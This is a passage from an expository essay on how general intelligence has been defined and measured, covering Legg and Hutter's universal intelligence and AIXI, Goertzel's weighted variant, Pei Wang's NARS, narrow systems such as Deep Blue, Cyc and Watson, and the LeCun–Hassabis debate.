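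No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because both depend on K. To be sure a program is the shortest one that produces something, one would have to run every shorter program. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. Even if K were known, AIXI's search through possible futures would take far too long, and an exact value of Υ would require the agent's results in infinitely many environments.

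Υ is therefore precise but not operational. Legg and Hutter defended this by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, which no finite set of checks can establish. If they defined randomness by the checks instead, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed every one. Legg and Hutter thought researchers should likewise define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests.

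They also outlined such a test, in which an examiner would generate random programs, run the agent in the environment each one describes, and weight the results. To avoid the problem with K, the examiner could use a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time. Four years later, Legg and Veness (2011) still described building a practical test as "not straightforward" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

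### Choosing the weights

Some critics denied that universal intelligence was possible. They relied on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. For every problem where a habit helps, there is another where it hurts just as much. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem assumes all problems are weighted equally, while their measure weights them unequally. Their answer is sound, but it means that any difference between agents' scores depends on the weights.

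In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) adapted the measure to finite machines and proved a No Free Lunch result for that version. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the measure's weighting of those environments.

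Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a *reference machine*, the idealised computer or programming language used to measure the length of programs. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, the description of chess is very short. A theorem limits this effect. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of that program.

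The ranking of agents can still depend on the machine. Suppose the two environments in the example swap description lengths on another machine, so the one B has mastered takes 3 bits and the other takes 10. B now wins, scoring about 0.125 to A's 0.013, although neither agent has changed. A 7-bit translation program would be enough to allow this swap. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that another machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

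Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. A contrived machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so that every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If AIXI uses a different machine, one can always choose the scoring machine so that AIXI's first action is the wrong one.

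AIXI can also go wrong because of its own reference machine. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter build a machine on which AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from the policy will end all reward permanently. As long as AIXI expects some reward from the policy, it never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is false. If the policy is bad enough, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, even though the same policy scores close to the maximum on the contrived one. Leike and Hutter conclude that a score on this measure is "entirely subjective".

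Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and perhaps nobody would choose one. Their proofs also do not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems very differently. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that the machine need only a short translation program to imitate a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Some of the bad machines are also close to the ordinary one. If AIXI departs from the policy only when it expects a reward below 0.001, programs for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the contrived one.

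Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the mistake is to treat intelligence as a property of software alone. What a program does depends on its hardware and environment, so changing either can turn success into failure. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and would judge software, body and environment together. Someone must still decide which tasks the combined system should face.

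### Rewards as goals, and unlimited computing

In the formula, an agent's only goal is to earn reward. Legg and Hutter chose this goal because an examiner cannot explain a task in words to a dog, or to most machines, but can reward the right behaviour. They argue that this is not very restrictive, since an environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else.

This approach has drawbacks, some of which Legg and Hutter acknowledge. A low score may mean that the agent could not do the task, or that it never worked out what the task was. A capable agent with its own aims may also ignore the rewards, as a five-year-old might ignore an examiner's stickers, and so score low despite its ability. The agent also must not control its own reward, because it could then give itself the maximum and do nothing else, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They say that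 a more accurate model would have a separate system to judge the state of the world and give out rewards, but they make it part of the environment for simplicity.

Legg and Hutter's measure counts only performance, so the inner life that Pennachin and Goertzel included in their description of general intelligence matters only if it affects behaviour. Legg and Hutter say the same of understanding in Searle's Chinese room. They would also give full credit to an enormous table that listed the right action for every situation, and say they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent is clever or absurdly inefficient inside.

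The third objection is that the measure ignores computing power. The agent and environment take turns, and the formula doesn't count how long the agent takes to choose each move. A machine that needed a century for each move would score the same as one that made the same moves in a second. Wang considers working within limited resources part of intelligence, so for him a measure that ranks AIXI highest leaves out something essential.

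Legg and Hutter replied that a resource limit in the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources anyway, the definition doesn't need to mention the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

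The rat example is a good argument for keeping intelligence and efficiency apart, as Pennachin and Goertzel did, and Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is a key goal of AI research. But the argument does not help much with machines that must act in time. The formula ignores how long an agent takes to think between turns, whereas a real driver has to act before considering every computable environment. The formula does reward efficiency in learning, because an agent that learns in fewer turns can collect more of the reward.

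### Goertzel's version for real environments

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) proposed a variant that partly addresses all three objections. People and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialised, and Goertzel wanted a definition that reflected this. His *pragmatic general intelligence* measures how well an agent achieves goals in environments, with one set of weights for goals and another for environments. Someone interested in household robots could give most of the weight to kitchens and cleaning.

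If the simple environment in the example has a weight of 0.2 and the complex one 0.8, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.90. Goertzel's second measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, adjusts the score for the computing resources the agent uses. If this means dividing by them, and B uses ten times as much computing as A, B's score falls to 0.09 and A is ahead again.

Goertzel also proposed a separate measure of an agent's degree of generality, to distinguish general from narrow AI. This addresses the problem of an agent that specializes in one simple environment, because such an agent can have a high score but a low degree of generality.

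The variant still requires the subjective choice that Leike and Hutter later criticised, but it makes that choice explicit. This is an improvement because people can argue more sensibly about whether kitchens deserve so much weight than about which idealised computer is natural. But two researchers with different weights may still rank the same machines differently, and the number is no longer presented as universal.

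### Where people come on the scale

Legg and Hutter describe universal intelligence as "in no way anthropocentric". Legg told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that they meant a broader concept "of which human intelligence is a specific case". Their framework treats a person as an agent like any other, who might respond to symbols by pressing buttons on a keyboard.

Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do. In very simple environments, a person should be able to spot the pattern and exploit it. But much of the brain is devoted to processing input from the human senses, and it may be of little help when the observations are strings of symbols produced by an arbitrary program. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs, and said that only experiments could settle the question.

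They did imagine one result that would set people apart. If people could score above a ceiling that no feasible machine could pass, they would have to be doing something that no computer can do. A later proof by Leike and Hutter makes this less likely. For a version of the measure that discounts distant rewards, they showed that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by following a stored list of AIXI's actions until the remaining rewards hardly matter. The list might be far too large for any real machine, so a ceiling for *feasible* machines remains possible.

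Even if human level were defined as the average Υ of some group of people, a machine could reach it without being able to do what people do. Suppose a person earns 0.4 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one, which here represents holding a conversation. The person's score is about 0.0510. A machine that earns 0.41 in the simple environment and cannot converse at all scores about 0.0513, so it counts as slightly above human level.

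*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap for AGI that Goertzel co-wrote, acknowledges that even full agreement on a mathematical definition of general intelligence "wouldn't address the human-level part of AGI". It places human intelligence somewhere between AIXI, which is completely general, and the specialised AI of the time. Human intelligence is broad, but it favours the kinds of environment in which people grow up. One could therefore try to define human-level intelligence in Goertzel's variant by giving those environments most of the weight. But someone would first have to describe them mathematically, which the paper calls a largely unsolved problem.

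In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) goes further, arguing that human-level intelligence is "not a definitional criterion but a sociological comparison". One reason is that people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, so "the level of a human" has no fixed meaning. The other is that people are not general in any formal sense. They do well on tasks their surroundings have prepared them for, such as working out what a speaker means, but badly on large sums that are trivial for a computer.

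The second reason counts against using people as a model of complete generality, an idea Pennachin and Goertzel had already rejected. The first is more serious, but it shows that the phrase is incomplete, not that it can never have a precise meaning. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. Once these are fixed and a particular group of people is chosen as the standard, "does at least as well as these people" is as exact as any other criterion. A system may not meet it for long, since Majumdar shows that even a slight change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI.

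## Intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources

Legg and Hutter left time and computing power out of their definition of intelligence, whereas Pei Wang's definition assumes that both are scarce. Since his 1995 doctoral thesis, Wang, who worked with Legg at Webmind, has defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources".

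Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts by contrasting conventional programs, which follow a procedure their designers fixed in advance, with minds, which do their best in whatever situation they meet. Ordinary computing works if someone can define the problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, has an algorithm for it, and has a machine with the resources to run it. Many problems people face fail at least one of these conditions. For example, comforting a friend is not a well-defined mapping, and although an algorithm for perfect chess exists, no computer has the resources to run it.

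### Finite, real-time and open

In Wang's terms, a system's knowledge is insufficient if it doesn't know a procedure that solves a problem perfectly, and its resources are insufficient if they don't allow it to carry one out. Wang turns this into three conditions that an intelligent system has to work under.

The system must be *finite*, with roughly fixed speed and memory that it manages itself. Every computer is finite, but for most, someone else manages these resources. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of saving a file to a full disk, where the user decides what to delete.

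The system must work in *real time*. New tasks can arrive at any moment, even while it is busy, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds to finish usually has no answer after two seconds, and its answer doesn't improve if it is given seven.

It must also be *open* to any new task or information in a form it can take in. A text-only system must deal sensibly with a statement that contradicts its beliefs or a request that nobody prepared it for, but it doesn't have to handle pictures.

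"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited resources, but they are sufficient for every sum it accepts. Wang makes this point against Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which a decision-maker doesn't consider every consequence. A system could cope with bounded resources just by refusing hard tasks, but openness rules that out. Insufficiency applies to the system's situation as a whole, so some of its tasks can still be easy.

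Wang calls a system adaptive if it uses its past experience to predict the future and divide its resources among its tasks. The attempt is enough, so an adjustment can be adaptive even if it makes things worse because the future turns out to be unlike the past. The change must also happen within the lifetime of one system, so the evolution of a species does not count.

### Counting evidence in NARS

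Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to meet this definition. It has a language for beliefs and tasks, a set of inference rules and a control mechanism, none of which is specific to any subject. It learns nearly everything else from experience, and it can revise any belief it has learned.

Suppose a delivery robot that runs NARS learns that Rex is a dog on Mill Street and that Rex is friendly. It then applies one of its inference rules to conclude that dogs on Mill Street are friendly. This step is invalid in classical logic, since the other dogs may not be friendly, but NARS stores the conclusion as a weakly supported belief.

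NARS gives each belief a truth value of two numbers. The *frequency* is the share of the evidence that is positive. The *confidence* is w/(w + k), where w is the total amount of evidence and k is a constant, usually 1. If the robot is sure of what it sees, each dog counts as one unit of evidence. Eight of the first ten dogs are friendly, but only four of the next ten are.

| Dogs met | Friendly dogs | Frequency | Confidence |
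|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Between the tenth dog and the twentieth, the frequency falls because a smaller share of the dogs have been friendly, while the confidence rises because the robot has more evidence. The higher the confidence, the less new evidence changes the frequency. After one friendly dog, a single unfriendly one would cut the frequency from 1 to 0.5. After twenty dogs, it would cut it only from 0.60 to 0.57. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. NARS adds up two sets of evidence in this way only when they do not overlap, because otherwise it would count some dogs twice.

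Wang says this truth value is not a probability. A probability is a single number, so it doesn't show whether 0.8 rests on ten dogs or a thousand. A statistician could keep the counts too, so the second number alone is not a big difference. A bigger difference is that probability theory requires a system's beliefs to be consistent with one another. Wang thinks no system with insufficient resources can guarantee this, so NARS only tries to reduce the conflicts among its beliefs.

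NARS can stay open to new information because it treats a contradictory report as further evidence. It works in real time by handling many tasks in parallel, in small steps, and giving more time to those with higher priority. It stays within a finite memory by forgetting. The priorities depend on its experience, so the same question may get a different answer at another time.

### Intelligent but incompetent

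A newly started NARS has almost no skills and could be far below a five-year-old at every practical task, but it would still be intelligent in Wang's sense because it can learn. By the same definition, a chess program that beats everyone but never changes has no intelligence, and neither does a collection of ten thousand such fixed programs, even if it outperforms people at ten thousand tasks. Wang calls a fixed ability "instinct" in an animal and "computation" in a computer.

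Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this consequence. For Wang, intelligence depends on what a system can learn to do, not on what it can already do. Conventional computers do many things perfectly, yet people don't think of them as intelligent, and Wang thinks this is because they learn little or nothing. If performance were enough, every useful program would be somewhat intelligent, and AI would be another name for computer science.

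*The Goal of Artificial Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book Wang published in 2006, supports this with an imaginary game. The game is simple enough for a supercomputer to check every possible line of play, but too complicated for a person. People would need intelligence to play it well, while a program would be world champion just by trying everything. Wang makes a similar complaint about AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale by considering every possibility. Legg and Hutter object that a definition needs no resource limit. Wang replies that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow.

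Wang considers intelligence useful in environments that change, but not too quickly. In a stable environment, a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient than one that learns, and in a completely unpredictable one neither works. He also thinks that anyone who has an efficient algorithm for a problem should use it rather than rely on intelligence.

AI researchers commonly complain that people stop calling a problem AI once a computer has solved it. Unusually, Wang thinks people are right to stop. In his view, finding the solution took intelligence, but running it afterwards takes only computation.

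Wang's definition also makes "human-level" a less natural goal. The phrase suggests a single scale, with existing AI below people and later machines possibly above them. Wang agrees that machines can overtake people, perhaps inevitably, if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve. But if it is a set of principles, a machine that follows them may be much more powerful than a person without having a higher kind of intelligence. Wang adds that people could still comprehend such a machine because they would already understand its principles. This is doubtful, since a beginner can know the rules of chess without understanding a grandmaster's plan.

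### Too vague, or too narrow?

Wang's online guide to the field reports two criticisms of the approach behind NARS. One is that it is vague, because nobody has fully formalised it. The other is that it is unintuitive, because the resulting system need not behave like people or have their abilities.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among many but argues that it can't be understood on its own, because readers learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means only from the two and a half pages of explanation that follow. Stone thinks the definition therefore fails the test of exactness, which Wang had adopted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap along with similarity to ordinary usage, fruitfulness and simplicity.

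The word "adapt" is part of the difficulty because it is so broad. *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) calls Wang's definition the most important so far, but points out that people also say sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. Thórisson would add that the system, or someone else, must be able to place arbitrary constraints on the adaptation, such as washing the dishes without breaking them, or before noon. This excludes both sand and evolution. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) instead defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments "according to certain principles" with limited resources. That wording shows that the disagreement is about the principles, which people still have to agree on.

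Other critics think the definition excludes too much. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describe two kinds of system that seem intelligent but may not fit it. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of knowledge or resources. Their example is a bee, which can navigate by landmarks, by the sun, by polarised light on cloudy days, and by keeping track of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" copes badly with such shortages but does something very impressive, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin want the definition to give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

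Wang's definition refers to a *capacity* to adapt, so an expert could meet it while rarely needing to adapt. One could test the bee by putting it in a situation its methods don't cover. If it learned a new way home, it would meet the definition, but if it had only its built-in methods, Wang would presumably call them instinct. The composer is a less convincing counterexample because nobody has an algorithm for writing a great symphony, so composing one already means working with insufficient knowledge. The remaining disagreement is about whether a rich but fixed set of abilities should count as intelligence.

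### "Given proper experience"

Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI needs only the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", in reply to critics who said that no system can solve everything. Even this claim is too strong if taken literally, because no amount of experience would let a computer work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Wang requires less of NARS, which only has to try to solve a problem.

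The 2007 claim seems hard to refute. If a system fails to learn chess in a month, its designers can say that the month did not provide the proper experience. If it succeeds, it has shown its potential only for chess. As with Nilsson's jobs, an examiner has to set the teaching and the tasks in advance.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes measuring intelligence by how fast a system's skill changes, S′(t), where S(t) is the system's score at time t. A conventional program's score is constant, so its rate is zero. In most machine learning, the score rises during training and then levels off. Wang wants a system that never stops learning, with a roughly constant rate.

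Suppose two systems take a test on ten unfamiliar tasks, get the same twenty hours of teaching and then take the test again.

| System | First score | Second score | Points gained per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 1.5 |

A ranks first both times on an ordinary test, but B ranks first on a test of learning, which psychologists call dynamic testing. However, the last few points on a test may be much harder to gain than the first few, so A may have had less room to improve.

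The rate of learning also depends on what a system already knows. Someone who plays draughts will probably learn chess faster than someone who has never seen a board game. Wang wants to separate intelligence, which comes mainly from a system's design, from skill, which comes mainly from experience. But a test of learning measures some of both. He concedes that any choice of tasks biases the result, so a test can provide evidence but never settle the question.

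Wang suggests comparing different versions of NARS by their designs. Other things being equal, he counts a version with a more expressive language, more inference rules or more senses as more intelligent. This avoids having to choose what to teach the systems, but it works only for closely related ones. Wang thinks it makes no sense to compare the intelligence of systems whose designers had very different ideas of what intelligence is. This position is consistent, but it means that no success by a very different kind of AI could show it to be more intelligent than NARS.

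A dynamic test therefore lets an examiner observe part of the potential that Wang and Goertzel described. It can show that one system learns more than another from the same lessons on the same tasks, but not that a system could learn to solve any problem in any domain.

### A map of the disagreement

Wang thinks AI researchers disagree partly because they all start from the human mind but try to reproduce different aspects of it. His guide distinguishes five readings of "intelligence".

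| What to reproduce | What the machine must share with people | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the neocortex | Many biological details may not matter |
| Behaviour | The way people respond | ChatGPT | Some human behaviour has psychological or social causes that a machine need not copy |
| Capability | Solutions to particular hard problems | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | No set of problems defines intelligence |
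| Function | Abilities such as reasoning, learning and planning | Soar | Separately developed abilities are hard to combine |
| Principle | A general rule for turning experience into action | NARS | One theory may not explain everything |

Suppose someone asks a machine for 17 × 24. To match human structure, it would have to go through the same steps as a brain. To match human behaviour, it might pause and perhaps get the answer wrong. To match human capability, it only has to answer 408. To match human function, it needs a general ability to multiply. On the principle reading, it should give the best answer its experience and the available time allow, even if it has never learned to multiply.

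Some researchers compare the different approaches to blind men who each touch one part of an elephant, and they hope to put the parts together. Wang instead compares the approaches to views of Mount Lu, which a poem by Su Shi describes as a range from one side and a cliff from another. The range and the cliff are views of the mountain rather than parts of it, so nobody can assemble the mountain from them. The multiplication example supports Wang up to a point, since one machine cannot both imitate human mistakes and always be right. But the readings overlap, and Wang allows a project to pursue several of them if one has priority.

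Wang also matches projects to his four readings of "general". He lists none that aims to solve all problems, although the name of the old General Problem Solver suggested that aim. He matches large language models to the aim of solving every problem people can solve, AIXI to solving every computable problem, and NARS to trying every problem the system can represent.

### Language models on Wang's map

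The February 2026 version of Wang's guide uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models and classifies it under behaviour. It shares that row with ACT-R, a model psychologists use to reproduce the results of experiments on people. Like NARS, ChatGPT relies on a single core technique, the strategy Wang favours. Wang traces many current arguments about language models to the view that a general system is one that can solve whatever people can. Wang notes that critics find this view too centred on humans and on behaviour.

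"Behaviour" is a good description of a model that learns to continue text written by people. It fits less well with the later training in which developers reward correct answers in mathematics or programming, which is closer to capability. The guide itself quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as reaching human level on professional and academic benchmarks, which is also a claim about capability.

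Whether language models are intelligent by Wang's own definition may depend on whether the notes a model saves for later conversations count as part of the system. In 2019 Wang wrote that deep learning, the technique behind language models, had trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece. If developers freeze a model after training, its skill rises and then levels off, as in Wang's description of machine learning. The model can still learn the rules of an invented game during a conversation and play better after a correction, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless it has saved notes that it can read later.

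Wang regards announcements that AGI has arrived as "only personal opinions", because researchers have not agreed on a definition or a measure of it. He also warns that people often credit a system with an ability after seeing it only once. Someone who says a model can plan, for example, may have seen it make one good plan, which is weak evidence that it can plan in most situations.

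## Deep Blue, Cyc, Watson and the dispute over what counts as narrow

Wang's warning about crediting a system with too much because of one performance also applies to chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring researchers very close to an ultra-intelligent machine. Muehlhauser quotes both remarks in his MIRI essay as a reason for humility. By 2013 computers had been beating the best players for about fifteen years, and AGI still seemed decades away.

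AGI researchers often explained what they meant by "narrow" by pointing to systems such as Deep Blue, Cyc and Watson. These systems fall short in different ways, so whether each counts as narrow depends on the criterion. *Breadth* is the range of subjects or tasks a system can handle now. *Learning* means gaining new abilities from experience or teaching. *Transfer* means applying existing knowledge or abilities to a new kind of task without being reprogrammed. *Autonomy* means that the system decides for itself what to do.

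### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Adams and colleagues call it a classic example of narrow AI because it could not readily apply its skill to any other problem "without substantial human reprogramming". It fails on breadth, learning and transfer, and even some of its hardware, the chips that generated and scored chess moves, was useless for anything else.

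It is less clear whether Deep Blue was autonomous. It was in the weak sense that nobody helped it choose its moves during a game, but Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a general system to have thoughts and worries of its own, which Deep Blue did not have.

Shortly after their remark about chess, Newell and his colleagues added that a machine might play excellent chess by a trick, something that was to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg". Its methods would be quite different from a person's, and people would learn little about human thinking from it. They knew of no such trick at the time, but Deep Blue's very fast search through possible moves was close to what they described.

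Later game programs make the reprogramming criterion harder to apply. Given only the rules, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its engineers did not have to write a new playing method for each game, but they did have to supply the rules and train it again. IBM now says on its website that Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, are not general because such systems cannot learn new tasks on their own, a stricter standard that would also make AlphaZero narrow.

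### Cyc

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in the mid-1980s to create true AI by writing down all of common sense in formal logic. Trained staff typed in everyday facts, for example that a glass will probably break if it falls on a stone floor. The team expected to need at least a million of these facts, on subjects from weather and health care to politics.

Pennachin and Goertzel thought that Cyc soon left the path to AGI. They granted that it had produced a useful store of knowledge and an interesting reasoning program, but they saw no systematic research aimed at an "autonomous, creative interactive intelligence". They did not object to its breadth, since Cyc covered an unusually wide range of subjects. Cyc fell short on autonomy, and largely on learning, because people did most of the work of acquiring its knowledge.

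Peter Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) defines general intelligence as the skills a system needs to acquire knowledge in many different domains, or "the ability to learn anything". A large stock of knowledge that people have entered counts for little by this definition, however many subjects it covers.

Yet Wang includes Cyc in the guide's list of representative AGI projects and leaves out Watson and AlphaGo. To be listed, a project has to be clearly aimed at AGI, and Cyc's team believed that a store of common sense was the largest part of building AGI. This criterion is sensible for a directory of research, but it depends on the builders' intentions, so it does not help decide whether a finished system is general.

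Cyc has a mixed record on transfer. Its facts and reasoning methods could serve many uses, and if someone added the fact that a new object was a kind of glass, Cyc could apply its existing knowledge about glass. But Eric Baum, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2006 AGI workshop, saw a general weakness in programs that reason from logical statements. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (2009), Baum points out that such a program has no information about an object that none of its statements mention. A program that could simulate physics could use the object's structure alone to work out what happens when it falls or turns over.

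### Watson

In 2011, IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show with clues about almost anything. Watson was one of the broadest systems of its time if breadth means the number of subjects, but nearly as narrow as Deep Blue if it means the number of tasks, because it only answered quiz clues.

Adams and colleagues had two objections to calling Watson general. The first concerns a clue about a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, for O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered Toronto. The roadmap attributes the mistake to Watson never having been to either airport, unlike any American frequent flier. This explanation is strained, because people can learn whom an airport is named after from a book, and plenty of people pass through O'Hare without finding out.

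Their second objection, about transfer, is much stronger. To use Watson's technology in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. A new employee at an insurance company needs only some training.

| System | Breadth | Learning | Transfer | Autonomy |
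|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | One game | No | No | Only in choosing moves |
| Cyc | Very many subjects | Mostly from people typing in facts | Partly | No |
| Watson | Very many subjects, one task | From past quiz questions, with engineers' help | No | Only in answering clues |

### A bundle behind one interface

An engineer could put all three systems behind one interface and keep adding more until the collection covered every task on some list. Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that selects which block of code to run based on a value. They saw it as an obvious risk for any AGI test that consists of a long list of tasks.

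They did not rule out the approach. Many of the tasks they had in mind test learning, so a bundle that passed would have to contain programs that could each learn a great deal. They also wanted to draw the test environment from a broad class, such as all preschools, which makes it harder to write a program for each task beforehand.

Muehlhauser's version is the "Kludge AI", which combines the best narrow programs into one system. Alfred Spector, then head of research at Google, proposed a similar "combination hypothesis", that a store of knowledge, language processing, neural networks and constant feedback from users would together become intelligent.

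Muehlhauser admits that the Kludge AI resembles a person in some ways. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, and most people are also bad or mediocre at most things and far above average at only a few. It might even have a general factor like the one psychologists find in people. If three copies ran on one, two and four computers, they might score 50, 60 and 70 at chess and 40, 55 and 70 at translation. These scores would be perfectly correlated even though the chess program cannot translate, so a general factor doesn't prove that a system is more than a bundle of separate programs.

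According to Muehlhauser, the Kludge AI would lack the ability to handle more or less arbitrary problems and to carry what it learns from one domain to another. If its route planner registers that a bridge has closed, its calendar program will still allow twenty minutes for a journey that now takes an hour, unless someone has connected the two. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that modules based on different approaches to AI were too different to work together in this way. They wanted a common form of knowledge that every part of the system could use.

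The interface is also a problem. If a user asks for help with a birthday party for a relative who is short of money and afraid of dogs, the interface has to work out which programs to use, what input to give each one and how to combine the results. An ordinary switch statement cannot do this. An interface that could do it for any request would need much of the intelligence that the bundle was supposed to replace, and it might reasonably count as a general system that uses narrow tools.

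### Are people bundles too?

Some psychologists think that people have specialised mental parts for particular problems. Peter Wason's card puzzle is a standard example. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people overlook the 7. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same.

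The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby attribute such results to dedicated mental modules. According to Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, they argue that people evolved modules for reasoning about social exchange and physical danger because those situations kept recurring, but have no module for arbitrary rules about cards, which did not recur.

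The evidence is also compatible with a mixture of specialised and shared processes. Kovacs and Conway (2016) explain the correlations between mental tests by overlapping processes, much as Godfrey Thomson did, and add that some of these processes help to control thinking in any domain. On this view, people have no single general ability, but their specialised abilities share some processes.

In a chapter of Goertzel and Wang's collection of papers from the 2006 workshop, Baum went further and concluded that human intelligence "is not in fact general". Baum takes understanding a domain to mean having mental programs that solve its problems. Evolution found compact programs of this kind for the domains that nature presents. A very compact program can solve a great many problems only by exploiting some simple structure behind them. It will then solve most new problems with the same structure,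 but there is no reason to expect it to work where that structure is missing.

In *Relevance Based Planning* (2009), Baum names causality and the geometry of ordinary space as two such structures. A child who has learned that pushing a toy moves it can apply this to almost any toy, but the lesson would be useless in a world where objects moved at random when pushed.

Baum also thinks that people can quickly build mental programs for domains they have never seen. His example is his own play at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Evolution supplied modules for space and planning, along with guidance for assembling them into something new, even though it did not prepare anyone for Sokoban itself. He therefore thinks people can handle many new domains, but not every possible one. A switch statement could not build programs for new domains, because someone has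 to write each of its programs beforehand.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued over the same question. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks the phrase means human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised and general only in the eyes of people. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to explore enough moves.

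Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer, and argued that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, modern science and aircraft with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

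LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but think it would not matter if it were. People have limited time, memory and attention, they argue, so they can deal with only a tiny share of all possible problems. People seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

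A small calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose a rule takes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or no. The ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, or about 10^308. A patient person with a notebook could learn any of these rules by writing down 1,024 results, which is roughly what Hassabis has in mind. With a hundred questions, however, the notebook would need about 10^30 entries. The person could then learn only rules with a pattern people can find, and nearly all possible rules have no such pattern.

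The disagreement is therefore about whether "general" refers to what a system could learn with unlimited resources or with the resources it has. Hassabis's reading makes the standard too easy, because a home computer that slowly tried every possible rule would also meet it. LeCun's reading makes the standard impossible to meet if it requires solving every conceivable problem, most of which nobody will ever need to solve. But a general store does not stock everything, and the name still distinguishes it from a shoe shop. LeCun argues well that people are not universal, but this does not show that they are no more general than a chess program.

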